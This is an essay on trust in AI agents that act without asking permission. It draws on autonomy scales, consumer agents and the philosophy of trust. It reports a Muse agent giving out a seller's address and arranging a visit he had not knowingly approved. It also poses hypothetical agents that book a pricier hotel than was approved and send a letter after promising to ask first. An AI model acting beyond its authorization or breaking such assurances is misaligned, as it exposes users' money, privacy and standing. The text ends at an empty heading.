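# Trust in AI agents that act without asking permission, compared with trust between people

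## AI agents that act without asking

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Definitions vary. After reviewing current products and older literature, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, defined agents as software that can make plans to fit its situation in unpredictable surroundings. They found that recent agents share some degree of autonomy. An agent breaks its goal into smaller tasks and carries them out without a person directing each one. Many of these agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it work in a browser, an inbox or a shop.

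People without technical training now use agents for errands such as booking a restaurant, planning a trip or clearing a backlog of messages, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). A user can ignore a chatbot's bad recommendation, but an agent that misunderstands may have spent the money or disclosed the secret before the user knows, as Roy Ka-Wei Lee writes in The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026). Users therefore have to decide in advance how much to leave to the agent, usually without a good way to inspect how it works. People face much the same problem with babysitters, brokers and new colleagues, and researchers have studied extensively how they handle it.

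### Three meanings of "without asking"

Acting "without asking" can mean that nobody requested the work, that nobody confirmed the action beforehand, or that the action went beyond what the user had allowed. These meanings are easily confused, and it is often unclear which one a complaint about an agent refers to.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behavior, without an explicit request, that is meant to meet a user's needs or problems. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces the company's consumer agent, gives an everyday example. A customer bought a television a few weeks ago, and the same set is now $300 cheaper. Without being asked, the agent notices the price drop and looks up the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only after the customer approves.

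An agent can act without confirmation even on work that someone requested. Suppose someone selling a bicycle online tells an agent to answer everyone who asks whether it is still available. The agent sends the replies without showing drafts, and the seller is glad not to see them.

An agent can also act beyond its authorization, which is the permission, stated or implied, that a user has given for an action. Suppose a traveler asks for a hotel room and approves one at $150. The room is gone by the time the agent reaches the checkout, so it books another at $190. The agent had a request and a confirmation, but the traveler had not agreed to the $190 room.

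Most of the difficulty is in judging what permission is implied, because people spell out very little of what they allow. For example, in Toronto in late September 2026, Matt Robb was using Muse, an agent made by Meta, to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports the same outline. Robb was out when the buyer arrived, although Muse's reply had suggested otherwise, and the buyer gave up after about 20 minutes.

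Robb had asked for help with the sale, but by his account he did not knowingly confirm the visit. It is much less clear whether Muse exceeded its authorization. Robb had switched on a standing permission for Marketplace messages, and EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that he expected another approval before any visit. David Singleton of Meta replied publicly that the company was looking into it, and that in similar earlier reports Muse had followed direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Sood keeps both explanations open, which seems right given the facts then available. Read literally, Robb's permission covered sending his address, because an address is just part of a message. But a friend who had agreed to "answer the messages" would probably have checked before inviting a stranger round, and Robb seems to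 have assumed that the software would do the same.

### Grades of autonomy

Engineers were grading the independence of machines long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater equipment. The scale's ten levels, slightly simplified, are as follows.

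1. The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.
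7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it determines that the human should know.
10. The computer does the whole job if it determines that the job should be done, and tells the human if it determines that the human should know.

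The important step for a consumer is from level 5 to level 6, because at level 6 a user's failure to respond counts as consent instead of refusal. A purchase that waits for the user to tap the screen is at level 5. Robb's pickup looks like level 7, since he learned of it when Muse told him afterwards.

The scale handles confirmation and reporting well, but it handles initiative badly and leaves out authorization. Initiative appears only at level 10, where the agent can also choose not to report what it did, so an agent that spots a refund unprompted and then waits for approval has no natural place on the scale. Because authorization is missing, an agent's level doesn't show whether it is acting within its user's wishes. The hotel agent went wrong at level 5, and an agent at level 10 could in principle stay within those wishes for years.

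Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made the scheme more flexible in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action) and pointed out that a designer can automate each to a different degree. In the television refund example, the agent finds the price, compares it with the receipt, and more or less decides on its own that a refund is worth having, but it acts only "if the human approves". They proposed choosing the degrees by looking first at the effects on the human operator, such as workload, awareness of what is going on and loss of skill, and then at the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

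Mitchell and colleagues instead grade agents by how much of the running program the AI model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between two paths, at the third it chooses which tool to use, and at the fourth it controls how long a multi-step job continues. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as the model gains more control, and that nobody should build agents that run their own code beyond predefined constraints. This scale is sensible for developers, but it doesn't always match what a customer experiences. OpenAI's agent can write and test code, so it ranks high on the scale even when it asks before every purchase.

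The scheme closest to the customer's side is the one by Oh and colleagues, who adapted earlier work on conversational systems. They call it intervention depth, meaning how far an agent goes on its own, and they distinguish three depths. An agent that *prepares* gathers or organizes material without presenting it or changing anything. One that *suggests* puts its work in front of the user for review. One that *executes* acts with no further confirmation. Depth is separate from the trigger, which is whatever sets the agent looking for useful work:

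- A user trigger is a request already under way. Someone asks for a flight, and the agent also looks up trains to the airport.
- An event trigger comes from outside, for instance an email announcing that the flight is cancelled.
- An agent trigger is a review that the agent starts by itself, such as going through old receipts in search of refunds.

Any trigger can be combined with any depth, whereas the 1978 scale did not separate the two. Separating them also lets depth vary from task to task. Oh and colleagues imagine a programmer who lets an agent change test code freely but reviews every change to the product itself. If the programmer starts reviewing the test code too after a run of errors, trust may be falling. Oh and colleagues therefore treat the depth a user allows as a rough behavioral measure of trust. I think it is a very rough measure for consumers, because someone may grant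 a permission in a hurry or without picturing what it covers. Robb's message setting could well be an example.

Choosing the right depth also appears to be a different skill from doing the work. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of AI model and surrounding software in 10 scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario had three simulated users who preferred different depths for different tasks. The correlation between scores for doing useful work correctly and scores for matching the user's preferred depth was only 0.34, so a more competent agent is only somewhat more likely to stop where its user would like. In a companion study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after one misjudged depth, even when the result was correct.

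### What customers can buy or install

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. The user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention, according to Fried's (2026) report from the launch, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Users can connect more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement.

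At first, private customers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month to use a dot. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan worldwide and opened them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that personal subscribers must be 18 or older and can pause a dot at any time. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a dot can fill in saved passwords with permission. In the United States it can also go through a shop's checkout, though the user still approves every purchase. A profile page lists what the dot is doing, what it is monitoring and what it has finished. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that users can copy them into conversations with other people.

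Muse came three weeks earlier, on September 8, and it is free. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it can book, buy and negotiate for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Setting up an account doesn't mean using Muse regularly. The Information obtained internal data from a few weeks after the launch and reported in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million used it in some way. It is unclear what the other million or so were doing, but some may have been reading things Muse had produced without a prompt.

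Meta launched Muse in the United Kingdom in November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that there too, shoppers must approve each purchase, even when they have already connected the shop and saved a payment card. Both companies, then, always stop the agent before it spends money. But Robb's trouble came from a message, which can give away things that a refund can't recover.

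OpenClaw, by contrast, is open-source software, so anyone may read, run and alter its code. Oh and colleagues name it among the frameworks that let people run a personal agent on their own device, using freely downloadable AI models and ordinary consumer hardware. Someone who installs it this way makes choices about access and approval that OpenAI or Meta would otherwise have made as the provider, the company that builds or sells the agent.

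### Trust between people as a guide

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. When an AI agent acts without asking, the truster is the user, whose money, privacy and standing with other people are at risk. The trusted party is the agent or, on some views, its provider.

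The clause about monitoring makes this definition useful for agents. A user who checks every draft and approves every payment is hardly vulnerable and needs little trust, far less than one who goes to bed while an agent works through the inbox. Philosophers disagree about whether software can properly be trusted or only relied on, and the definition does not settle this. It also does not specify what the expectation should rest on, for which the same three scholars proposed the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

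Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were writing about people in organizations, and most research on trust between people likewise concerns parties with motives, reputations and something to lose. If a friend had given out Robb's address, Robb could have asked why, and the friend would have risked the friendship and perhaps some embarrassment. Muse has no obvious counterpart to any of this. Meta has a reputation and revenue to protect, but the message to the buyer did not come from its staff, and the company's interests are not simply Robb's. The identity of the trusted party is also less fixed than with a person. In November OpenAI began sending a dot's tasks to different underlying models, as Forlini notes, so a good record under one name may be the work of several systems.

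Some findings about trust between people might also apply to AI agents. A person only needs to remember ten successful bookings to expect the eleventh to go well, whoever or whatever made them. Resentment at a betrayal, however, seems to require someone who could have chosen better, and an apology may count for less when the one apologizing loses nothing by it. Which findings depend on the other party having motives, a reputation and something to lose, and which would hold for anything a person depends on?

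## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance. Relying on something means acting as if it will happen, which doesn't require much confidence that it will. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) cites Richard Holton's point that people may rely on something only because they have no better alternative. A commuter with only one bus home relies on it even when it probably won't come.

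On the usual view, trust is reliance plus something else. Annette Baier, whose essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of the modern debate, distinguished the two by what happens when they fail. One of her examples was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbors used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbors might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, as a friend who had promised to wake them would have.

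If Baier is right, a good test of whether people can trust an AI agent is whether it could betray them. Many philosophers think it couldn't.

### The skeptical argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If a user trusts something, it can betray the user. If the user merely relies on it, it can only disappoint.
2. Only something capable of goodwill, of responding to the fact that someone is counting on it, or of making a commitment can betray anyone.
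3. An AI agent is capable of none of these.
4. So a user can rely on an AI agent but cannot trust it.

The second premise has to be about the capacity for goodwill, because a friend who sells a secret shows no goodwill at the time. The premise also combines three rival accounts of what trust adds to reliance, and a skeptic needs only one of them to be correct.

The first premise has a possible exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, the parents are arguably disappointed but not betrayed. This exception doesn't help the case for trusting AI much, since someone who starts an agent on small errands is normally testing it, not trying to improve its character.

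Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives a full modern statement of the argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted, in response to a European Commission expert group that wanted AI itself to be trustworthy. Ryan breaks trust into five components: confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, vulnerability to it, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about its motivation. AI can satisfy the first three. Some theories of trust require only these, but Ryan argues that such theories describe reliance rather than trust. Ryan's example is a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can predict the employer's behavior, but it would be odd to call the employer trustworthy.

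Ryan argues that AI fails on the other two components because it has no feelings, so nothing matters to it, and because nobody can hold it responsible. The paper covers only "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. An agent that can both negotiate the price of a sofa and book a dentist appointment is hardly narrow in that sense. The main argument still applies to such an agent, because a wider range of skills doesn't by itself give it feelings or make it appropriate to blame. But Ryan also supports the argument by describing AI's emotional reactions as "pre-defined and programmed", which is a poor description of a language model, because nobody wrote its replies in advance.

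Other skeptics focus on motives. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) stresses that AI has neither goodwill toward patients nor any motivation to act in their interests. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) holds that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint but not betray. That definition is surely too strict, because someone who gives away a friend's secret out of cowardice betrays the friend without wanting to hurt anyone.

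### An agent that breaks its word

The three accounts in the second premise lead to different conclusions about whether an agent has betrayed someone or only malfunctioned. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to draft a letter to a landlord who is holding back a deposit. The agent replies, "I will ask before I send." An hour later, it sends the letter without asking, including a threat of legal action that the tenant would have removed.

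On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, and they betray that trust if they act from ill will, selfishness or indifference. The agent never had any goodwill, and if its friendly tone led the tenant to think it did, the tenant was mistaken about what the agent is. The tenant has therefore been disappointed rather than betrayed.

The goodwill account is the best-known version of the second premise, but probably the weakest. It doesn't fit some cases between people, either. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor purely because of the doctor's professionalism. Holton pointed out that a con artist relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. If people can trust without expecting goodwill, an AI agent's lack of goodwill doesn't show that nobody can trust it.

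Karen Jones first held a version of the goodwill account but later gave it up. Under her 2012 definition, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her for (quoted in Donati, 2024, *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*). She must therefore be able to recognize that they are counting on her.

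How the letter came to be sent matters here. If the earlier exchange had dropped out of the text the model was working from, nothing in the system registered the tenant's dependence when the letter went out, and the nearest human equivalent is forgetting. If the assurance was still there, and the model's written reasoning mentioned it and then concluded that a deadline mattered more, this looks much more like a person breaking their word. A skeptic can answer, with Ryan, that a system to which nothing matters can't really have reasons. That may be right, but it is a claim about the minds of AI systems that the letter doesn't settle.

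*Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) proposes rewarding agents during training for responding suitably to the trust people place in them. Jones herself wrote in 1996 that people can only rely on machinery, but allowed that they could trust agents, "natural or artificial".

Katherine Hawley's account (2014) suits the case best because it ignores motives. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who depends on the leftovers is only relying on the colleague. If the two have talked about eating together tomorrow, it begins to be a matter of trust, and that person may reasonably expect an apology if the colleague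 lets them down.

"I will ask before I send" sounds like a commitment, but it could also be a forecast, like a sign saying that the doors close automatically. One difference is that breaking a commitment leaves somebody owing something. Hawley notes that a vase's owner may demand an apology from a friend who breaks it, but that it would be silly to demand one from a shelf that collapsed under it. The agent can produce the words of an apology, but it has no means of its own to put things right with the landlord, whereas the provider does. On Hawley's account, then, the sentence is most naturally read as a commitment by the company whose product displayed it.

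Simion and Kelp resist this conclusion. They argue, as Nejati-Mehr and colleagues report, that an artifact's functions bring norms that it is in a sense obliged to follow. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have the kind of obligations that would ground trustworthiness. Their doubt seems fair, since a blunt knife fails at its function without wronging the cook.

Researchers on AI systems also use the word "commitment", but they use it for what a party will do rather than for what it owes, which is Hawley's sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party will follow through. For example, an AI system might credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas a person cannot forget it at will. By that standard, software that blocks every unapproved email makes a more credible commitment than most people could.

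Hawley's account doesn't capture cases where we trust someone to break a commitment, and this gap matters for proactive agents. Andrew Kirton (2020) describes a shipwrecked sailor struggling in the water who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. A tenant might similarly count on the agent to break its word if the landlord's deadline fell at three in the morning. People often want a helper who knows when an instruction has stopped making sense.

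### Ropes, designers and borrowed agency

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, rejects the second premise, arguing that one kind of trust attributes nothing to the trusted party. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to not question that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a further disposition to turn away doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still overcome this resistance.

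A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope while worrying about it, whereas an experienced climber relies on it without giving it any thought. Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer put the danger out of mind.

Nguyen explains the feeling of betrayal by the way people make outside things part of their own thinking and acting. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists and assumes that an empty afternoon is free. People are annoyed when a shelf collapses, but they react much more sharply when a car's steering or their own memory fails, because something that had been working as a part of them has stopped. A user who no longer wonders whether the agent has paid the gas bill has made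 the agent part of their thinking and acting in the same way.

Skeptics can say that being "betrayed" by a rope is just a figure of speech. Nguyen answers that there must be some reason why people use it, but also concedes that objects are not open to moral criticism. A skeptic can therefore accept nearly everything in the paper and still deny that an AI agent can betray anyone in the moral sense.

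A more serious objection comes from one of Nguyen's own examples. Farmers depend on the weather but don't seem to feel betrayed by it. Nguyen suggests that this is because people don't try to integrate things that clearly have "some degree of agency of their own". A proactive agent seems to have that kind of agency. People would soon stop taking a calendar for granted if it moved appointments on its own initiative. People have agency too, and Nguyen allows that soldiers in a close unit duck without thinking when one of them shouts. But people can integrate with one another partly because each responds to the other's needs, and whether an AI agent does that is disputed. A proactive agent may therefore be too independent for people to trust it as they trust a rope, without being responsive enough for them to trust it as they trust a comrade. Nguyen's account works well for an agent that pays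 the same bill every month, but less well for one that finds its own work.

Sanford Goldberg (2017), as summarized by Nguyen, accepts that the sense of betrayal is real but thinks it is directed at the people behind the product. On this view, the tenant is really angry at the company. Ryan would largely agree, and says users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but can trust the company and its staff.

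Nguyen raises two objections. The first is that the makers of some modern systems no longer understand or control them. Ryan has a good answer to this, which is that a carmaker can't excuse a crash by pointing to its self-driving car's autonomy. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can doubt a thing without doubting its maker. A climber may wonder whether an old rope is still sound after all the falls it has held, whatever the manufacturer's intentions. A user may likewise think a provider completely honest and still doubt a particular agent that has six months of stored notes and access to a work inbox.

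Perhaps the two views are about different things. Goldberg's is about where blame should go, and the rope example is about what to expect next. Even so, Goldberg's view has an awkward case in OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. Much of the setup is the user's own, and it isn't obvious who has betrayed whom. (Who is legally responsible is a further question.)

Another reply is to deny the third premise and credit AI systems with limited agency. Chen argues that they have "derived" intentionality, meaning that their internal states are about things in the world, as beliefs and plans are, but only because of the people who design and use them. Chen adds that people increasingly build their plans around AI, which makes it less plausible to call their attitude mere reliance. But because derived intentionality comes from people, this reply risks leading back to them and turning into Goldberg's.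 Growing dependence is also weak evidence of more than reliance, since, as Chen admits, people are highly vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them.

Donati rejects both the claim that trusting artificial agents is simply a mistake and the attempt to stretch ordinary theories of trust to fit them. She holds that dealing with a robot surgeon has a moral side that dealing with a shelf lacks. That seems true, but the seriousness of the harm can't fully explain the difference, because a badly built bridge can kill people too.

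Mark Coeckelbergh requires even less for "quasi-trust", only that a machine appear to people as a kind of social other. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, and it is hard to dispute that the trust is unwarranted. But Coeckelbergh may well be right about what users do.

### Watching and trusting

A separate argument starts from the user's behavior. Trusting people involves leaving them some discretion, so past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work but secretly follows the car all the way there. It would be strange to call this trust by the end of the trip. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots.

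The claim that trust rules out monitoring or precautions needs limits. A quick glance doesn't destroy trust, and neither does taking out extra insurance before lending a teenager the car. Nobody seems to have said how much checking or precaution is too much. Psychologists may not need such a threshold. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers often tie trust to not monitoring, whereas Mayer, Davis and Schoorman explicitly separate the two. For example, a manager may trust the staff enough to do without weekly reports but still read them because they arrive every Friday.

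On the philosophers' view, a user who approves every email, booking and payment relies on the agent to write emails but doesn't trust it to send them. Trust is usually trust *to do something*, though, and this user still depends on the agent to wait for approval, to send the same draft it showed on the screen, and to include the awkward parts in any summary. The agent also reads the inbox, where there may be nothing to approve. The tenant with the angry letter had meant to approve every step, which is why the broken assurance did so much damage.

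Approving every step still requires trust, but it moves much of that trust from the agent's judgment to the permission system, which is easier to build and test. A provider can check whether its software ever sends an unapproved email far more easily than it can check whether the agent writes good letters to landlords.

Approvals also reveal little about the user's attitude. Dots and Muse require approval for purchases however much the customer trusts them. A new user may be checking now so they can stop later, like the beginners in Nguyen's paper who practice falling onto the rope until it bores them. A user who taps "approve" without reading, as people may after many requests, has in effect adopted Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, even though the log shows that they approved each request. This is one more reason to be careful with Oh and colleagues' suggestion that trust can be measured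 by the depth of action a user allows.

Monitoring an AI agent is also easier in one respect. People often avoid checking up on a colleague for fear of hurting them. If an agent has no feelings to hurt, the main reason not to check is the time and attention it takes. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats all trust in roughly these terms. It separates the moral side of trust from its practical function, so that a party's record of keeping promises determines whether to deal with it at all, and trust then determines how often to check on it. This account leaves out most of what Baier cared about, but it describes a sensible way to supervise software. It also shows that careful users give up some of the benefit of delegating, since someone who reads every draft closely saves some typing but perhaps not much attention.

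### What the dispute changes

If the skeptics are right that there is no goodwill behind an AI agent's warmth, a user should give that warmth no weight and look at what the agent has done on similar jobs. Among people, warmth is at least a weak sign of goodwill, although con artists exploit it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they have demonstrated any competence.

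Whether an agent can be trusted or only relied on also affects how far people can depend on its assurances. If the agent can't itself make a commitment such as "I will ask before I send", the assurance is only as dependable as the mechanism behind it and the company behind that mechanism. A provider that lets its agent give such assurances should enforce them in the software or stop the agent from giving them.

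Ryan wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", partly because "trustworthy AI" can draw attention away from the people responsible. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly warns that the term encourages people to see AI as human. Changing the label probably wouldn't do much by itself. It would be more useful to demand consistency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that trusting or distrusting something is one way of treating it as a person, so a safety case that depends on a system being only a tool can't also depend on its honesty. Likewise, a company that markets its agent as a loyal assistant who keeps its word is badly placed to call it a mere tool when it breaks its word.

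People can trust an AI agent in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense. Paul Faulkner calls something close to this "predictive" trust and distinguishes it from "affective" trust, the only kind that can be betrayed. Ryan would call the predictive kind "reliance", but a user who goes to bed while the agent works takes the same risk whichever term is used.

The philosophers are also asking whether it would be fitting for users to feel betrayed, not whether they do. If customers react to an agent's broken assurance as they would to a broken promise, providers will have to deal with that reaction even if the skeptics are right. The tenant also can't learn from any account of betrayal how likely the agent is to send the next letter without asking permission.

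## What people base their trust on

The tenant needs evidence to guess whether the agent will send the next letter without asking. People decide how far to trust another person by looking for signs of a few qualities, and the conclusions they draw from those signs are usually right about people. Some of these conclusions also apply to an AI agent, while others make sense only when applied to the company behind it.

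### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier researchers had proposed anywhere from one to ten qualities that make a person trustworthy. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reduced them to three.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain. Colleagues may trust a technical expert with an analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other person wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". A mentor shows benevolence by helping a junior colleague for no reward. Integrity is the truster's impression that the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone who puts profit above everything else is consistent, but few people would credit them with integrity. People judge integrity partly by what third parties report and by whether a person's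 actions match their words.

A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A skilled and honest mentor with no particular attachment to a junior colleague might use that colleague's confession of a mistake for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to share with whom could do just as much damage.

Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but they don't trust that boss enough to bring any. Cooperation doesn't prove trust either, because people cooperate with colleagues they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any misconduct.

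The model's remaining element is the truster's propensity to trust, since some people are more willing than others to trust in general. This propensity matters most before they know anything about the other party. It isn't the same as gullibility. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, describes an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. A person's propensity to trust people also differs from their propensity to trust automation, according to *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness in human-agent teamwork*. Someone who readily leaves a key with the neighbors may still be wary of an agent, or the other way round.

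Research on trust between people supports the model fairly well. *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor in nascent and established relationships* reports that a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues found that ability, benevolence, integrity and propensity to trust each had a positive relationship of its own with trust. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 338 studies and found that seeing another person as trustworthy correlated at 0.41 with that person's expertise, 0.32 with their reliability and 0.27 with their reputation, but only 0.22 with the truster's own propensity to trust. Belonging to the same group had a stronger correlation than any of these, 0.57, though people may also be quicker to see someone they trust as part of their group.

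An AI agent can supply plenty of evidence of its expertise and reliability, but it isn't obviously a member of anyone's group. A shared mental model, in which both parties understand the task the same way, looks more achievable than group membership. It correlated with trust at 0.42, and its absence explains the hotel booking well, since the traveler considered $150 a limit and the agent treated it as a starting point.

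### Judgment and feeling

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Cognition-based trust comes from judging that someone is competent and dependable, while affect-based trust comes from an emotional bond and mutual care.

The study covered 194 managers and professionals, whose answers yielded 175 pairs of colleagues. Each rated 11 statements about a particular colleague on a seven-point scale. The statements about judgment, which measured cognition-based trust, covered things like professionalism, track record and careless work. Those about feeling covered things like whether the two could talk freely about difficulties and whether both would feel a loss if one moved to another job. Respondents also reported how closely they monitored the colleague and how much they protected themselves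 against them. Those answers were statistically indistinguishable from low cognition-based trust, which gives some support to the philosophers who think that monitoring someone is incompatible with trusting them.

McAllister expected affect-based trust to grow when people see help as freely chosen, and not as part of the helper's job or a way of getting ahead. An agent that finds a refund nobody asked about is doing part of what its provider sells, even though it looks much like a colleague who stays late to help with someone else's report. So the refund is good evidence of the agent's skill but almost no evidence that anybody cares about the customer.

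Some researchers question the division between trust based on judgment and trust based on feeling. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature...* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 studies and concluded that the usual questionnaires don't really capture affect. The statements meant to measure feeling are mostly about judgments of the relationship and barely mention emotion or mood. The two kinds of trust also tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.76 in an earlier meta-analysis of teams. Legood and colleagues prefer to treat trust as a single willingness to be vulnerable that can have many bases.

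That seems the better way to define trust, but the distinction may still predict something useful. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* reports that a high opinion of someone's competence could mostly substitute for an emotional bond when people considered relying on that person, but not when they considered disclosing something to them. With an AI agent, people make both decisions at once. A user who connects an inbox to let the agent handle delivery notices also gives it access to the hospital test results and the messages about a quarrel with a sister.

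### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See looked for machine equivalents of ability, integrity and benevolence. They settled on three grounds for trusting automation, which Lee and Neville Moray had identified in 1992.

| Quality of a person | Ground for trusting automation | Question about an agent that pays bills |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does and has done | Has it paid the right amounts on time? |
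| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it check an unusual bill before paying? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intention | Did the provider build it to handle this kind of bill? |

Lee and See's "performance" closely matches Mayer and colleagues' "ability", except that it includes reliability. Mayer and colleagues instead count unreliability against a person's integrity. Most people would probably make the same distinction between machines and people. A roommate who forgets to pass on the rent one month in six seems not to take the promise seriously, while an agent with the same record just has a high failure rate.

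Process is a looser match for integrity. A pump's control program can suit the situation perfectly without having any principles. An agent built on a language model is closer to a person in this respect, because a user can compare what it says with what it does, such as whether it asks first after saying it would. But Lee and See expect people to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms, and a user can't follow how a language model works internally. The user can read the agent's account of what it did, but that account comes from the same system.

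The match between purpose and benevolence is the weakest. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, and they use the designers' intentions instead. But a machine can do what its designers intended without being good for the person using it. A slot machine, for example, performs reliably, its method suits the task, and the gambler uses it as the designers intended. Benevolence requires a wish to do the truster good apart from any profit, and a commercial provider can hardly claim that as its reason for building a product. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* similarly concludes that people and machines both have ability, but that integrity and benevolence don't apply as well to machines.

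Trust between people also runs in both directions. A person who knows that a friend is counting on them may behave better because of it, and the friend knows this. Lee and See find no such symmetry between people and machines.

People can also gather evidence about a machine in a different order than they would about a person. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early in a relationship, since people can ask others about it, and benevolence to matter more as the two people get to know each other. In 1996, Muir and Moray found roughly the reverse with machines. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with considerable faith in it, and its dependability and predictability became important later. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available at the time. A new customer of Dots or Muse has read the provider's description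 of the agent's purpose but has no record of its performance to check that description against.

### The same behavior from a person and a machine

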